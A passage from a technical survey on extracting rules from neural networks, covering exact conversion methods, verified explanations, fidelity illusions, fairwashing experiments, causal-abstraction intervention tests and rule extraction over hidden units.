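Results from complexity theory support some of this caution. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. A method is fast in this sense if its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. No fast method is known for any NP-hard problem. Zhou reports a 1996 result by Golea that extracting rules from trained networks is NP-hard in many cases, and so is learning rules directly from data. Training a network first therefore does not avoid the difficulty in general.

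Checking a given rule is also hard. Wurm proved that deciding whether interval, linear or M-of-N rules hold for a ReLU network is co-NP-complete. Given a logical formula, Wurm builds a network whose output reaches 1 only if some combination of true and false values satisfies the formula. The rule "the output is below 1" then holds exactly when no combination satisfies the formula, so a fast rule checker could also quickly decide whether any such formula can be satisfied.

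These results concern the worst case, and today's solvers can prove some rules quickly. *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) uses a solver called Marabou to prove a rule by refuting its negation, much as Thrun did. Its rules test units in the network's later layers. For a network trained on handwritten digits, the solver proved a rule for the digit 5 in 15 seconds. A rule for the digit 2 took 20 minutes, and the solver excluded only six of the nine other digits before running out of time on the other three.

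The quick proof is less impressive than it looks because the rule for 5 nearly restates the network's answer. The rule tests a layer of ten units, apparently the network's scores for the ten digits, and requires unit 5 to be above 2,202.6 and eight of the other units to be below 1,779. Only unit 9 leaves much to prove, because its limit of 2,664 is higher than unit 5's minimum. The rule for 2 tests an earlier layer with 32 units. Both proofs apply only within limits set by the training images that satisfy the rule, not to every possible image.

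### Exact conversion with NN2Rules

A method can also convert the whole network into rules through steps that preserve its behaviour, rather than proving rules one at a time. The kind of output limits what this conversion can achieve. Wurm proved that no finite set of interval, linear or M-of-N rules can fully determine the numerical output of a ReLU network, unless that output is constant. A rule can confine the output to a range within some region, but a slightly different network can produce different values in that region and still satisfy every rule.

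Classes are easier to describe exactly. As long as the same ReLU units stay on, the network's output is a linear function of its inputs, so a finite set of linear conditions can define each class. The difficulty is that even 20 hidden units can have about a million on-off patterns.

Lal and Mithal (2022), in *NN2Rules*, carry out this conversion for networks whose inputs are categories. Their example network judges whether a tomato is ripe from its colour (red or yellow) and size (small, medium or big). Each category is an input that is 1 if it applies and 0 otherwise:

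n₁ = ReLU(4·red + yellow + small + 2·medium + 2·big − 5)

n₂ = ReLU(3·red + 2·yellow + 2·small + 3·medium + 3·big − 5)

The network answers "ripe" when n₁ + n₂ − 1 is above 0.

If the tomato is red, both units equal medium + big, which is 1 for a medium or big tomato and 0 for a small one. If it is yellow, both units are 0. NN2Rules stores each unit as a list of such conditions, with a linear function for each. Substituting these functions into the output gives 2·(medium + big) − 1 for red tomatoes and −1 for yellow ones. The exact rules are therefore "if red and medium, then ripe" and "if red and big, then ripe".

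To find the conditions for a unit, the algorithm fixes one feature after another until the remaining features can no longer change whether the unit is on. It always takes the features in the same order, which makes it quick to combine the lists from different units but splits some rules into several. If size alone decided the answer, the algorithm would still need one rule for big red tomatoes and another for big yellow ones, because colour comes first.

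Lal and Mithal tested the method on four data sets, using networks with hidden layers of six and three units. They divided each numerical feature into three ranges, so the rules are exact for networks that receive only those ranges. The full rule lists have 100% fidelity by construction. They also made shorter lists by keeping only the rules that applied to at least one training example.

| Data set | Possible inputs | Distinct positive training cases | Rules in full list | Rules in short list | Fidelity of short list | Its fidelity on the network's errors |
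|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 108,864 | 1,793 | 12,802 | 553 | 99.2% | 98.2% |
| Contraception | 18,432 | 344 | 2,064 | 134 | 95.9% | 93.3% |
| Nursery | 12,960 | 6,663 | 280 | 242 | 98.5% | 53.1% |
| Cars | 1,728 | 414 | 182 | 163 | 94.5% | 53.8% |

The 12,802 income rules are proved to match the network, but anyone is unlikely to read them all. A table of all 108,864 possible inputs and the network's outputs would also have perfect fidelity, and the rule list is only about one-ninth as long. On the income and contraception data, the full rule list is longer than a list of every positive training case, although a list of training cases would not cover new inputs.

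Lal and Mithal conclude that users can safely prune the lists, but the last column shows that this is not true for users who want to find the network's mistakes. On the nursery data, pruning removed only 38 of 280 rules, but the shortened list reproduced barely half of the network's errors. An ordinary decision tree trained without access to the network reproduced 87.5% of them.

### Networks that are already formulas

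A designer can avoid conversion by restricting the network from the start. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended*, from September 2026, uses a logic in which truth values range from 0 to 1:

x AND y = max(0, x + y − 1)

x OR y = min(1, x + y)

NOT x = 1 − x

When values are only 0 and 1, these are the usual logical operations. Each unit computes a weighted sum plus a bias, and replaces results below 0 with 0 and results above 1 with 1. Suppose every weight is −1, 0 or 1, with p weights equal to 1 and n equal to −1. The unit is then exactly an AND if its bias is 1 − p, and exactly an OR if its bias is n. An input with weight −1 appears in the formula with a NOT.

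For example, a unit with weights 1 and −1 and a bias of 0 outputs max(0, x − y), which is "x and not y". If every unit meets the conditions, a reader can write the network's exact formula.

Whole-number weights alone are not enough to meet the conditions. A unit with three weights of 1 and a bias of −1 is neither an AND, which needs a bias of −2, nor an OR, which needs 0. On binary inputs it computes "at least 2 of 3", a readable M-of-N rule that the conditions don't cover. The extraction procedure then tries to rewrite the unit as a combination of two-input units and, if no combination is exact, keeps the closest one.

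The paper also covers deeper networks in which a shortcut adds a layer's input to its output. The unit that adds them has two weights of 1, so it is always an AND when its bias is −1 and always an OR when its bias is 0. The units inside the layer do not have this guarantee.

Training such a network to meet the conditions is the hard part. One training method reached whole-number weights in all ten runs on MONK-3, one of the benchmarks Thrun had used, but in only six of ten on a mushroom data set and none on a breast cancer data set. Two other methods always produce whole-number weights, but their formulas generally have to be rewritten approximately.

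The best result is an exact formula for MONK-3, "not (body shape or jacket colour)", which has 97.2% accuracy. The formula is hard to use as printed because it doesn't specify which shape or colour. The same training method averaged only 71.4% over its ten runs. On heart disease, the best average of any method was 60.7%, while a network that always gave the same answer scored 60.0%. The paper also reports 85.0% accuracy for one heart disease formula, but this conflicts with its results table, where every run of the method that produced the formula scored 60.0%.

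In *Neural Network-Based Rule Models with Truth Tables*, Benamira, Guérand and colleagues take a similar approach, extracting an exact set of rules from networks originally designed for formal verification. Neither approach helps an auditor who has to explain an ordinary network already in use.

### Guaranteeing one prediction at a time

Guaranteeing a single prediction is a more modest goal. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of an input's feature values that guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. "Minimal" means that removing any value from the set would break the guarantee, although a different, smaller set may exist.

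Take the network that outputs 1 when at least two of a, b and c are on, and an input with all three on. The usual procedure tries to free one feature at a time:

1. Free a. With b and c still on, the output is always 1, so the explanation does not need a.
2. Free b as well. With only c fixed, the output can be 0, so b has to stay.
3. Free c instead. With only b fixed, the output can again be 0, so c has to stay.

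The explanation is "b and c are on", which also gives a proved rule, "if b and c, then 1". Starting with c instead of a would have given "a and b". Thrun's widening of intervals around a single input is an early, similar method.

Each step requires a proof, which takes a lot of computation for large networks. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, tested a network with about 230,000 ReLUs on handwritten digits. They used a weaker guarantee, which let the free pixels change by at most a quarter of their range. A standard explanation still kept 452 of the 784 pixels on average and took about four hours per image. Explanations for colour photographs took more than seven hours each.

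The verifier had run out of time on all 452 pixels without showing that any of them mattered. De Palma and colleagues call such an explanation too large to be meaningful. Their alternative sorts pixels into those for which the verifier finds a change that alters the network's answer and those it cannot decide. Averaged over only three images, it found 207 pixels of the first kind and 249 of the second, and took about 74 minutes per image. The network had been trained to resist small changes.

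### From single predictions to global rules

*From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026) combines many such explanations into rules for a whole network. The networks classify the nodes of a graph, such as scientific papers linked by citations. A Simple Graph Convolution network (SGC) mixes each paper's features with those of papers up to two links away, then applies a linear classifier. An explanation consists of pairs such as "this neighbouring paper contains this word".

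Because the score is linear, the method needs no solver. For each rival class, it adds up the contributions of all the pairs it keeps and of the free pairs that favour the rival. If none of these totals is negative, the kept pairs guarantee the prediction. The guarantee covers removing words that are present but not adding new ones.

To generalise from one node to others, Cavalcante and Rocha replace each specific neighbour with its distance. A condition becomes "this word appears in the node's explanation through a paper one link away". They then train a decision tree to predict the network's outputs from these conditions, and each path through the tree is a rule. The table compares the results with LogicXGNN, an earlier rule extraction method for graph networks.

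| Data set | Average pairs per explanation | Global rules | Conditions per rule | Fidelity | LogicXGNN rules | LogicXGNN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAShapes (artificial) | 4.0 | 6 | 2.5 | 100% | 4 | 100% |
| Cora | 67.4 | 77 | 8.1 | 90.7% | 318 | 78.6% |
| Citeseer | 61.7 | 72 | 9.5 | 83.5% | 445 | 76.6% |
| PubMed | 629.2 | 31 | 4.2 | 99.9% | 153 | 69.7% |

The fidelity scores are not as strong as they look. Each condition depends on the node's explanation, which can't be computed without the network's prediction, so applying a rule to a new paper requires running the network first. The explanation also favours words that support the predicted class, so it may reveal the class the rule is supposed to predict. This could account for part of the advantage over LogicXGNN.

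The global rules also lose the guarantee, as Cavalcante and Rocha acknowledge. On PubMed, each guaranteed explanation covers one node and contains up to 45,288 pairs. The 31 global rules are short enough to read, but the only evidence for them is a fidelity score on test nodes.

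## When matching predictions is not enough

A fidelity score is evidence only about inputs that resemble the test data. Even on those inputs, rules can match a network's answers and still give the wrong reasons for them.

### Agreement that disappears on new inputs

*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) tests whether a simplified copy of a network still matches the original on unfamiliar inputs. The networks are small transformers, the type used in modern language models. A transformer's attention weights set how much each earlier position in a sequence contributes to the current prediction.

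One task was to close brackets. The training data had 200,000 sequences with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. To choose the right closing bracket, a network has to find the most recent opening bracket that is still unmatched. The trained networks were almost perfect on bracket arrangements that were not in the training data, but about 75% accurate when the nesting was deeper than in training.

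Friedman and colleagues then simplified the internal values that determine the attention weights, keeping only the directions in which those values vary most. With four dimensions left, the simplified copy made the same prediction as the original on nearly 100% of familiar arrangements. On unfamiliar arrangements their predictions differed considerably more often, although the original was almost always right. The copy seems to have kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth is odd or even, and lost the finer detail that the network needs for harder sequences.

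Another simplification, which gave all the attention to the single highest-scoring position, matched the network well except on deeper nesting. There it was slightly more accurate than the network, so an auditor who relied on it would instead overestimate the network's accuracy.

The gap also appeared in networks that predict the next character of computer code. Friedman and colleagues trained them on Java and simplified one attention component at a time. For one component, the simplified network's agreement with the original on words repeated from earlier in the code was 75% for Java and as low as 61% for programming languages not in the training data. Java code with deeper nesting produced no clear gap, so unfamiliar inputs do not always produce one.

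These copies are simplified networks, not if-then rules, but the problem applies to extracted rules too. One of the simplifications groups internal values into clusters, which researchers have long done to extract rules from recurrent networks. Anyone who plans to rely on rules in new conditions should measure fidelity separately on inputs from those conditions.

### Rules that hide a forbidden feature

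A rule can match a network on every real input and still test a different feature from the one the network uses. *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) shows this with two features that are always equal in the data: x₁, which users accept, and x₂, which is forbidden. The model outputs 1 when x₂ is at least 0, and users are given the rule "if x₁ is at least 0, then 1". The rule has perfect fidelity, but it hides the model's use of x₂.

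An input such as x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1 would expose the difference, but no real case looks like that. TREPAN's unrealistic queries are useful here because they would include many such inputs.

Real features are rarely identical, but Lakkaraju and Bastani also prove that misleading rules with high fidelity exist when the acceptable features are enough to closely reconstruct the forbidden ones.

Lakkaraju and Bastani used data on about 32,000 US defendants released on bail to test the effect on people. They asked 47 law students which features a model should and shouldn't use to predict whether a defendant will flee or reoffend. The students most clearly wanted to exclude race and gender, and most wanted to include earlier jail terms and earlier failures to appear in court. Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that used race and gender and ignored the two features the students most wanted.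 They extracted three sets of rules from its answers. They showed each of 41 students from the original group either the model itself or one set of rules, and asked whether the student would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Fidelity | Share who trusted the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | 9.1% |
| Rules with race, gender and the wanted features | 98.9% | 10% |
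| Rules with none of these four features | 97.3% | 70% |
| Rules with only the wanted features | 98.2% | 88% |

Only about ten students saw each version, so the percentages are rough, but the gap between 9.1% and 88% is very unlikely to be due to chance. The instructions had warned the students that the explanations showed correlations, not causes. The fidelity scores were no help to them, since all three sets of rules scored within two points of each other.

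In a follow-up, six other students could ask for different views of the model, such as how it treats defendants of different races. Only one trusted the model. This suggests that interactive explanations reduce the problem, though six people are too few to show by how much.

A company could exploit the same weakness deliberately. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, use that term for giving a false impression that a model respects ethical values. Their algorithm, LaundryML, searches for rule lists with a low value of

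(1 − β) × error + β × unfairness + λK

Here error is the share of people on whom the rules and the model disagree, and K is the number of rules. Unfairness is the difference in how often two groups receive the favourable answer. The constants β and λ set the penalties for unfairness and length.

On census data, a model that predicted who earns more than $50,000 had an unfairness of 0.13 between men and women. LaundryML found a rule list with 90.8% fidelity and an unfairness of 0.058. Gender was the second most important feature in the model and the least important in the rule list. On criminal records from Florida, the best rule list cut unfairness between racial groups from 0.17 to 0.08, but its fidelity was only 74.8%.

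High fidelity offers little protection against rules that hide a model's bias. Suppose a model approves 30% of men and 17% of women for a loan, and a third of the applicants are women. Rules that copy the model but approve another 13% of women show no gap between men and women, yet they disagree with the model on only 4.3% of applicants, so their fidelity is 95.7%. Fidelity among women alone would be 87%, a clearer warning. An auditor who has the model's own answers could also compare the approval rates directly, so the rules are most likely to deceive people who see only the rules.

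A drop in fidelity is not a reliable sign of manipulation. Aïvodji and colleagues had noticed that the rules matched the model slightly less well on people outside the group they were built for. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021) tested whether such a drop could reveal manipulation, using four data sets and models that included neural networks. Explanations that at least halved the apparent unfairness kept a fidelity above 92% on the census data and above 81% on the Florida records. Their fidelity was similar on new people and even on other models trained for the same task.

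*The Bouncer Problem* (2019) proposes looking for contradictions between a remote service's decisions and its explanations of them. A single case in which the explanation implies a different answer from the one the service gave would prove manipulation. This test is less useful against one global set of rules, because honest rules with 91% fidelity also disagree with the model on 9% of cases. It can also fail against individual explanations, since the paper constructs misleading ones that never contradict the service's answers.

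### Different rules from the same network

Some extraction methods give different rules each time they run. Hemker and colleagues call a method stable if repeated runs on the same network produce identical rules. To test this, they kept the data and the trained network fixed and changed only the extraction method's random seed. ECLAIRE produced different rule sets across runs, while CGXplain produced the same set every time. Hemker and colleagues attribute the instability to the tree learners that ECLAIRE and similar methods rely on.

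Identical rules are a strict requirement, because two rule sets can look different and mean the same thing. Take the network that outputs 1 when at least two of a, b and c are on. A tree that tests a and then b gives these rules for output 1:

- a and b
- a and c, but not b
- b and c, but not a

A tree that tests c and then a gives a different list:

- a and c
- b and c, but not a
- a and b, but not c

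Both lists are exact, but a stability test that compares their text would count the difference as a failure. Instability is more serious when the rule sets disagree about some inputs or about which features matter. The three explanations of the bail model show how much rules with nearly equal fidelity can differ, and an unstable method may pick among such rules by chance.

Stability does not guarantee faithfulness either. A method that returned the rule "if x₁ is at least 0, then 1" on every run would be stable, but the rule would still use the wrong feature. Running a method several times is an easy way to find out which of its rules depend on chance, but the rules that appear in every run need further tests.

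### Rudin's objection and the replies

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that any explanation used alongside a model must differ from it somewhere, because an explanation that matched the model completely would make the model unnecessary. Rudin concludes that "Explanations must be wrong." Rules that agree with a model 90% of the time are wrong about it 10% of the time. A user who can't tell which cases those are has no good reason to trust the rules or the model they describe.

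A second problem, which Rudin considers more important, is that an explanation can make almost the same predictions as a model while using entirely different features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial system that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple linear model to the COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in it and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But race is correlated with age and criminal history, and Rudin thinks COMPAS may use only those two. If so, ProPublica's model included a feature that COMPAS does not use, which is the reverse of the bail experiment, where the rules hid a feature that the model used.

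Rudin recommends replacing black boxes with models that people can read directly. On the COMPAS task, a list of three rules about age and the number of past crimes was as accurate as COMPAS itself, which needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person.

The 12,802 rules that NN2Rules extracted for the income network match it on every possible input, so "must be wrong" is too strong. But those rules did not make the network readable, so it is still reasonable to claim that rules short enough to read will usually be wrong about a complicated network on some inputs.

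*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) accepts this limitation but argues that approximate rules can still give real understanding if users remain aware of where the rules depart from the network. It compares the rules to scientific models, which scientists learn from even though they contain deliberate simplifications that are strictly false.

Users can often meet that condition for the network's answers. Anyone with both the rules and the network can run them on the same patient and compare their answers. Thrun's proved rules go further, because they are guaranteed wherever they apply and give no answer elsewhere. The network's reasons are much harder to check. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) describes critics' view that such explanations are rationalisations, and agreement on a patient's diagnosis does nothing to refute that view.

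*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* also replies that readable models are themselves simplifications of complex systems. This is true but doesn't answer Rudin, because a list of three rules that simplifies the causes of crime still describes exactly how the list itself reaches a decision. A better reply is that Rudin's advice helps someone who is choosing a model, but an auditor may have to examine a network that is already in use. The remaining option is then to test whether an explanation matches the network's reasons as well as its answers.

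### Network B and the intervention test

Two small networks show what such a test has to detect. Network B is the other XOR network from the discussion of TREPAN's limits:

h1 = step(x1 − x2 − 0.5)

h2 = step(x2 − x1 − 0.5)

y = step(h1 + h2 − 0.5)

Its output unit computes "h1 or h2", whereas network A's computes "h1 and not h2", a difference that comparing inputs and outputs cannot reveal.

If h2 is fixed at 1 for every input and the rest of each network runs as usual, the output unit's sum in network A becomes h1 − 1.5, which is never above zero. In network B, it becomes h1 + 0.5, which is always above zero.

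| x1 | x2 | Normal output of both | Network A with h2 set to 1 | Network B with h2 set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

An intervention test sets one or more hidden units to chosen values, runs the rest of the network and compares the output with what the rules predict for those values. The rule "h1 and not h2" predicts 0 whenever h2 is 1, so it passes on network A and fails on network B.

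The hidden activations of these two networks differ on two of the four inputs, so someone who can see them could tell the networks apart without changing anything. But, as with the two rules for network A, only an intervention can show what the output unit computes. No input turns on both of network B's hidden units, so "h1 or h2" and "exactly one of h1 and h2" agree on every input. Setting both units to 1 by hand gives an output of 1, which fits the first rule but not the second.

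### Causal abstraction

The theory of causal abstraction generalises this test to rules and algorithms whose variables don't correspond neatly to single units. It defines when a simple algorithm counts as a description of what happens inside a network. The algorithm consists of variables, each computed from earlier ones. For network A, the variables could be u ("x1 or x2") and v ("x1 and x2"), with "u and not v" as the output.

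A researcher first has to state where in the network each variable is. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) defines an alignment in two parts. One part divides the network's units into separate blocks, with one block for each variable and a last block for units that play no role. The other part translates the values in each block into values of its variable. Let τ be the complete translation from network states to algorithm states, and let ω be the matching translation for interventions. The algorithm A is a causal abstraction of the network N if

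τ(N(x, I)) = A(x, ω(I))

for every input x and every intervention I that has a counterpart in the algorithm. In words, a researcher can intervene on the network and then translate the result, or translate first and then intervene on the algorithm, and the outcome must be the same.

Researchers mostly use interchange interventions, which avoid setting units to arbitrary values. They run the network on a "source" input, record the activations of the units that are supposed to hold one of the algorithm's variables, and copy those activations into a run on a different "base" input. They then make the same swap in the algorithm and compare its output with the network's. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of tested pairs on which the two outputs agree.

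Take the base (1, 0) and the source (1, 1), and swap v. In the algorithm, u remains 1 and v becomes 1, so the output changes from 1 to 0. In network A, copying h2 from the source has the same effect. In network B, h2 is 0 for both inputs, so the swap does nothing and the output remains 1. With four inputs there are 16 pairs of base and source, which gives these scores:

| Network | Units that supposedly hold v | Pairs that match the algorithm |
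|---|---|---|
| A | h2 | 16 of 16 |
| B | h1 | 10 of 16 |
| B | h2 | 10 of 16 |
| B | h1 and h2 | 11 of 16 |
| B | none | 11 of 16 |

Interchange accuracy needs a baseline, just as fidelity does. Even with no activations copied (last row), the network matches the algorithm on 69% of pairs, because many swaps don't change the correct answer.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that several alignments can exist between the same network and the same algorithm. Different algorithms can also seem to fit the same network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe a case in which two research teams each gave an apparently valid account of how the same model solved the same task, but the two mechanisms were inconsistent.

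### The objection that any algorithm fits

Large networks often spread a variable over many units, so researchers rarely look for it in single units. Instead, they convert a layer's activations into new coordinates with a reversible function called an alignment map. They make the swap in those coordinates, then convert back. Distributed alignment search trains the map to make the network's outputs after each swap match the algorithm's. Most studies allow only rotations, which are a kind of linear map.

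Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without a limit on the alignment map, the test cannot distinguish between algorithms that solve the task. Under fairly weak conditions, for any algorithm and any network that both solve the task, some map makes the algorithm fit the network. The main conditions are that different inputs always give different activations in every layer, and that some activations produce each possible output.

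Network B as it stands does not meet these conditions. Both hidden units are off for the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1), so no map from the hidden activations can tell these inputs apart. The algorithm for network A does distinguish them: when v is set to 0, it outputs 0 for the base (0, 0) and 1 for the base (1, 1).

A slight change to network B removes this protection. Use steep sigmoids in the hidden layer and replace x1 − x2 with x1 − 0.9x2 in h1. The network still computes XOR, but each input now has its own hidden state. A map can then give every input its own value of a coordinate for u and its own value of a coordinate for v. The 4 values of each coordinate make 16 combinations:

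1. Four combinations belong to real inputs, and the network already answers those correctly.
2. The other 12 arise only when someone swaps a coordinate between inputs.
3. The map is free to convert each of those 12 into any unused hidden state, so it can choose one that produces whatever output the algorithm requires.

The map makes the modified network B pass all 16 tests as an implementation of network A's algorithm, although the network still works the way the original network B does.

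Sutter and colleagues showed that training can find such maps in practice. In one experiment, language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters had to complete a sentence in which one of two named people gives something to the other. The algorithm's hidden variable recorded the order of the names. With a flexible map, the algorithm perfectly fitted untrained models with random weights. It also fitted the two smallest models, which never learned the task. The researchers scored the maps on examples held back from training, so the fit probably did not come only from memorising individual pairs.

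Restricting the map could address this problem, and the same experiments support doing so. Linear maps fit almost perfectly only for the fully trained 410-million-parameter model, so they distinguished a network that had learned the task from one that had not. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) adds that nobody had found a variable that a pretrained large language model stores non-linearly and uses in its computation. However, small networks trained from scratch sometimes store information non-linearly, and a linear test would miss it. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how flexible the map should be.

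Allowing only linear maps is not a complete defence either. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a language model with an added neuron that records whether the subject of a sentence is masculine or feminine. Nothing in the model uses this neuron. Another direction in the same layer determines whether the next verb is singular or plural, and a linear map can combine the neuron with that direction.

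Suppose the inert neuron is −2 for "man" and 2 for "woman", and the number direction is −1 for a singular subject and 1 for a plural one. The state is then (−2, −1) for "the man" and (2, −1) for "the woman". Copying only the coordinate along the diagonal, at 45° to both directions, from "the woman" into "the man" adds 2 to both numbers and gives (0, 1). The verb changes from "is" to "are", as if the model used gender to choose between singular and plural.

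Sutter and colleagues call this a parasite feature. They found examples in pretrained models, on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. They conclude that passing an intervention test is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful account of a network.

Makelov and colleagues had raised a related problem in 2023, when they warned that distributed alignment search can succeed by activating directions that are normally dormant. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argued that even intuitive and desirable explanations count as illusions under Makelov and colleagues' definition, and that the illusions seen in practice came from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their method. This reply is less effective against parasite features, because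 the direction that controls the verb is active in normal use and the map links it to an unrelated concept.

An ordinary fidelity test catches the error in the imaginary model. Without any intervention, the model still continues "the woman" with "is", which contradicts the claim that a feminine subject produces a plural verb. Fidelity and intervention tests miss different errors, so it makes sense to require both.

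### Four tests for tabular models

Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026) do require both in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*. A tabular foundation model is a pretrained transformer that receives a table of labelled rows and predicts the labels of new rows without further training. The researchers studied three of these models, TabPFNv2, TabICLv2 and Mitra, on 49 classification data sets. The models are almost equally accurate, between 85.4% and 86.4%, and the researchers wanted to know whether they reach their answers in the same way.

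For each model, Biloš and colleagues looked for a simple rule that could stand in for the final stage of the computation. They counted a rule as faithful only if it passed four tests:

- The rule's probabilities have a correlation of at least 0.85 with the model's.
- The rule's accuracy is within 3 percentage points of the model's.
- The rule and the model agree on individual predictions, with a kappa of at least 0.8.
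- The rule survives an intervention that preserves only the parts of the model it names.

The rule for TabPFNv2 is a weighted vote. For each new row, the model's ninth layer assigns an attention weight to every labelled row, and the rule predicts the class with the largest total weight. If two rows of class 1 get weights of 0.6 and 0.3 and a row of class 0 gets 0.1, the rule predicts class 1, whose total is 0.9 against 0.1 for class 0. The rule for TabICLv2 averages the internal representations of the labelled rows in each class and assigns a new row to the class with the nearest average. TabPFNv2's rule passed all four tests on 40 of the 49 data sets, and TabICLv2's did on 43.

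A weighted vote was also the best rule for Mitra, but it was 4.5 points less accurate than the model, so Biloš and colleagues did not count it as faithful. Yet in their results, the vote for TabPFNv2 is 5.0 points less accurate than that model on average. That vote can have passed on 40 data sets only if the gaps on the other nine average about 14 points or more. The vote's correlation with the model's probabilities does fall as the number of classes grows, from 0.93 with two classes to 0.80 with ten.

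The interventions give clearer evidence. When Biloš and colleagues made TabPFNv2's ninth layer give equal attention to every row, accuracy fell from 87% to 49%, the score of a model that always predicts the most common class. TabPFNv2 therefore needs its usual attention pattern in that layer. This does not prove that the vote is the whole computation, and the researchers think later parts of the network may contribute when there are many classes.

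They also applied each rule to the other model. Class averages calculated from TabPFNv2's representations were 33 points less accurate than TabPFNv2 itself, and the vote was about 40 points less accurate than TabICLv2. The two models are a realistic-scale example of networks A and B, with nearly equal scores but different intermediate steps.

Biloš and colleagues nevertheless describe their rules as "not claims about internal computation". That seems too modest for a rule about attention weights in a particular layer, but they are right to warn that the rest of the network is unexplained. They value the rules partly for predicting where each model will fail. If TabPFNv2 acts like a weighted vote, changing the labels of the rows that receive the most attention should reduce its accuracy. If TabICLv2 relies on distances to class averages, distorting those distances should reduce its accuracy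 too. Both attacks worked as predicted, on altered data unlike the benchmark tables the researchers had used to derive the rules.

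## Rules written over hidden units

Several methods extract if-then rules whose conditions refer to the units of one internal layer, such as "if unit 7 is on and unit 12 is off, then street". Like the rules that Biloš and colleagues found for tabular models, these rules leave everything before that layer unexplained. Because the methods never translate the units back into inputs, they avoid the substitution that made DeepRED run out of memory, and they work on much larger networks.

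Most of them follow four steps:

1. Choose a layer, run the training examples through the network and record the activations there.
2. Turn each activation into a hidden predicate by comparing it with a threshold.
3. Learn rules that predict the class from these true-or-false values.
4. Measure the rules' fidelity on test examples.

For network A, the result would be the familiar rule "h1 and not h2". Anyone applying it to a new input has to run the network's first layer to find out whether h1 and h2 are on. The rules replace only the part of the network after the chosen layer.

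### ERIC and convolutional filters

*ERIC* (Townsend, Kasioumis and Inakoshi, 2020) applies this procedure to VGG16, an image network with 13 convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. Each convolutional filter produces a grid of activations, one for each position in the image. ERIC adds up their absolute values to get one number per filter, and counts the filter as on if that number is above its average over the training images. A tree learner similar to C4.5 then learns to predict the class from these on-off values. Like TREPAN, it learns from the network's predictions instead of the true labels.

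Townsend and colleagues trained ten networks to classify photographs of roads, one for each way to pick three of five classes. The most accurate rules distinguished desert roads, forest roads and streets. They classified 90.3% of test images correctly, compared with 94.7% for the network. There were 25 rules with 127 conditions in total, using at most 33 of the 512 filters in the last convolutional layer. One rule was "if LW and not SG, then street", where LW and SG are arbitrary codes for two filters.

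Across the ten networks, the rules were on average about 10 percentage points less accurate than the network, with gaps ranging from 0.1 to 21.3 points. The smallest gap was for desert roads, forest roads and highways, where the network was 81.5% accurate and the rules 81.4%. Those accuracies are consistent with any fidelity from 62.9% to 99.9%, so the smallest gap is not necessarily the best result. Townsend and colleagues also measured fidelity, which rose when they allowed longer rules and was generally higher for layers closer to the output.

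They also extracted rules for several layers and chained them together, working back from the 13th convolutional layer to the 8th. Accuracy fell as they added layers, and the number of conditions grew exponentially, even though they had made the tree learner stop earlier to limit the growth.

### NeSyFOLD and rules with exceptions

Padalkar, Wang and Gupta (2024), in *NeSyFOLD*, changed both the threshold and the rule learner. Their threshold for a filter is

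0.6 × mean + 0.7 × standard deviation

where both figures describe the filter's overall response across the training images. If the mean is 10 and the standard deviation is 5, the threshold is 9.5. If the standard deviation is 15, it rises to 16.5, so a filter whose response varies widely has to respond more strongly to count as on.

The rule learner, FOLD-SE-M, produces default rules with exceptions, such as "birds fly, except penguins". It first looks for conditions that cover many examples of one class and few of the others. It then learns a second rule that describes the examples the first one covers wrongly, and this becomes the exception. Exceptions can have their own exceptions. Suppose filter 54 is on in 90 bathroom images and 10 bedroom images, and filter 3 is on in those 10 bedroom images but in none of the bathroom images. The learner could produce "bathroom if filter 54 is on,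 except if filter 3 is on".

The finished rules form an ordered list, and the first one that applies gives the answer. This keeps the rules short, but to understand a rule far down the list, a reader must remember that none of the earlier ones applied.

Padalkar and colleagues tested the method on indoor scenes and German traffic signs. They also trained the network further with Elite BackProp, which makes only a few filters respond strongly to each class.

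| Task | Network accuracy | ERIC fidelity | NeSyFOLD fidelity | NeSyFOLD fidelity after extra training | Conditions (same order) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 scenes | 97% | 89% | 93% | 93% | 52, 28, 12 |
| 3 scenes | 94% | 82% | 85% | 87% | 118, 49, 16 |
| 5 scenes | 85% | 65% | 67% | 70% | 171, 131, 30 |
| 10 scenes | 70% | 39% | 46% | 49% | 208, 131, 65 |
| 43 traffic signs | 98% | 73% | 75% | 85% | 626, 418, 99 |

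NeSyFOLD's rules are shorter than ERIC's on every task, and their fidelity is slightly higher. The comparison is indirect, because ERIC's code is proprietary and its figures come from earlier publications about separately trained networks. The extra training makes the rules much shorter still, but they then describe the retrained network rather than the original, as in González and colleagues' experiments.

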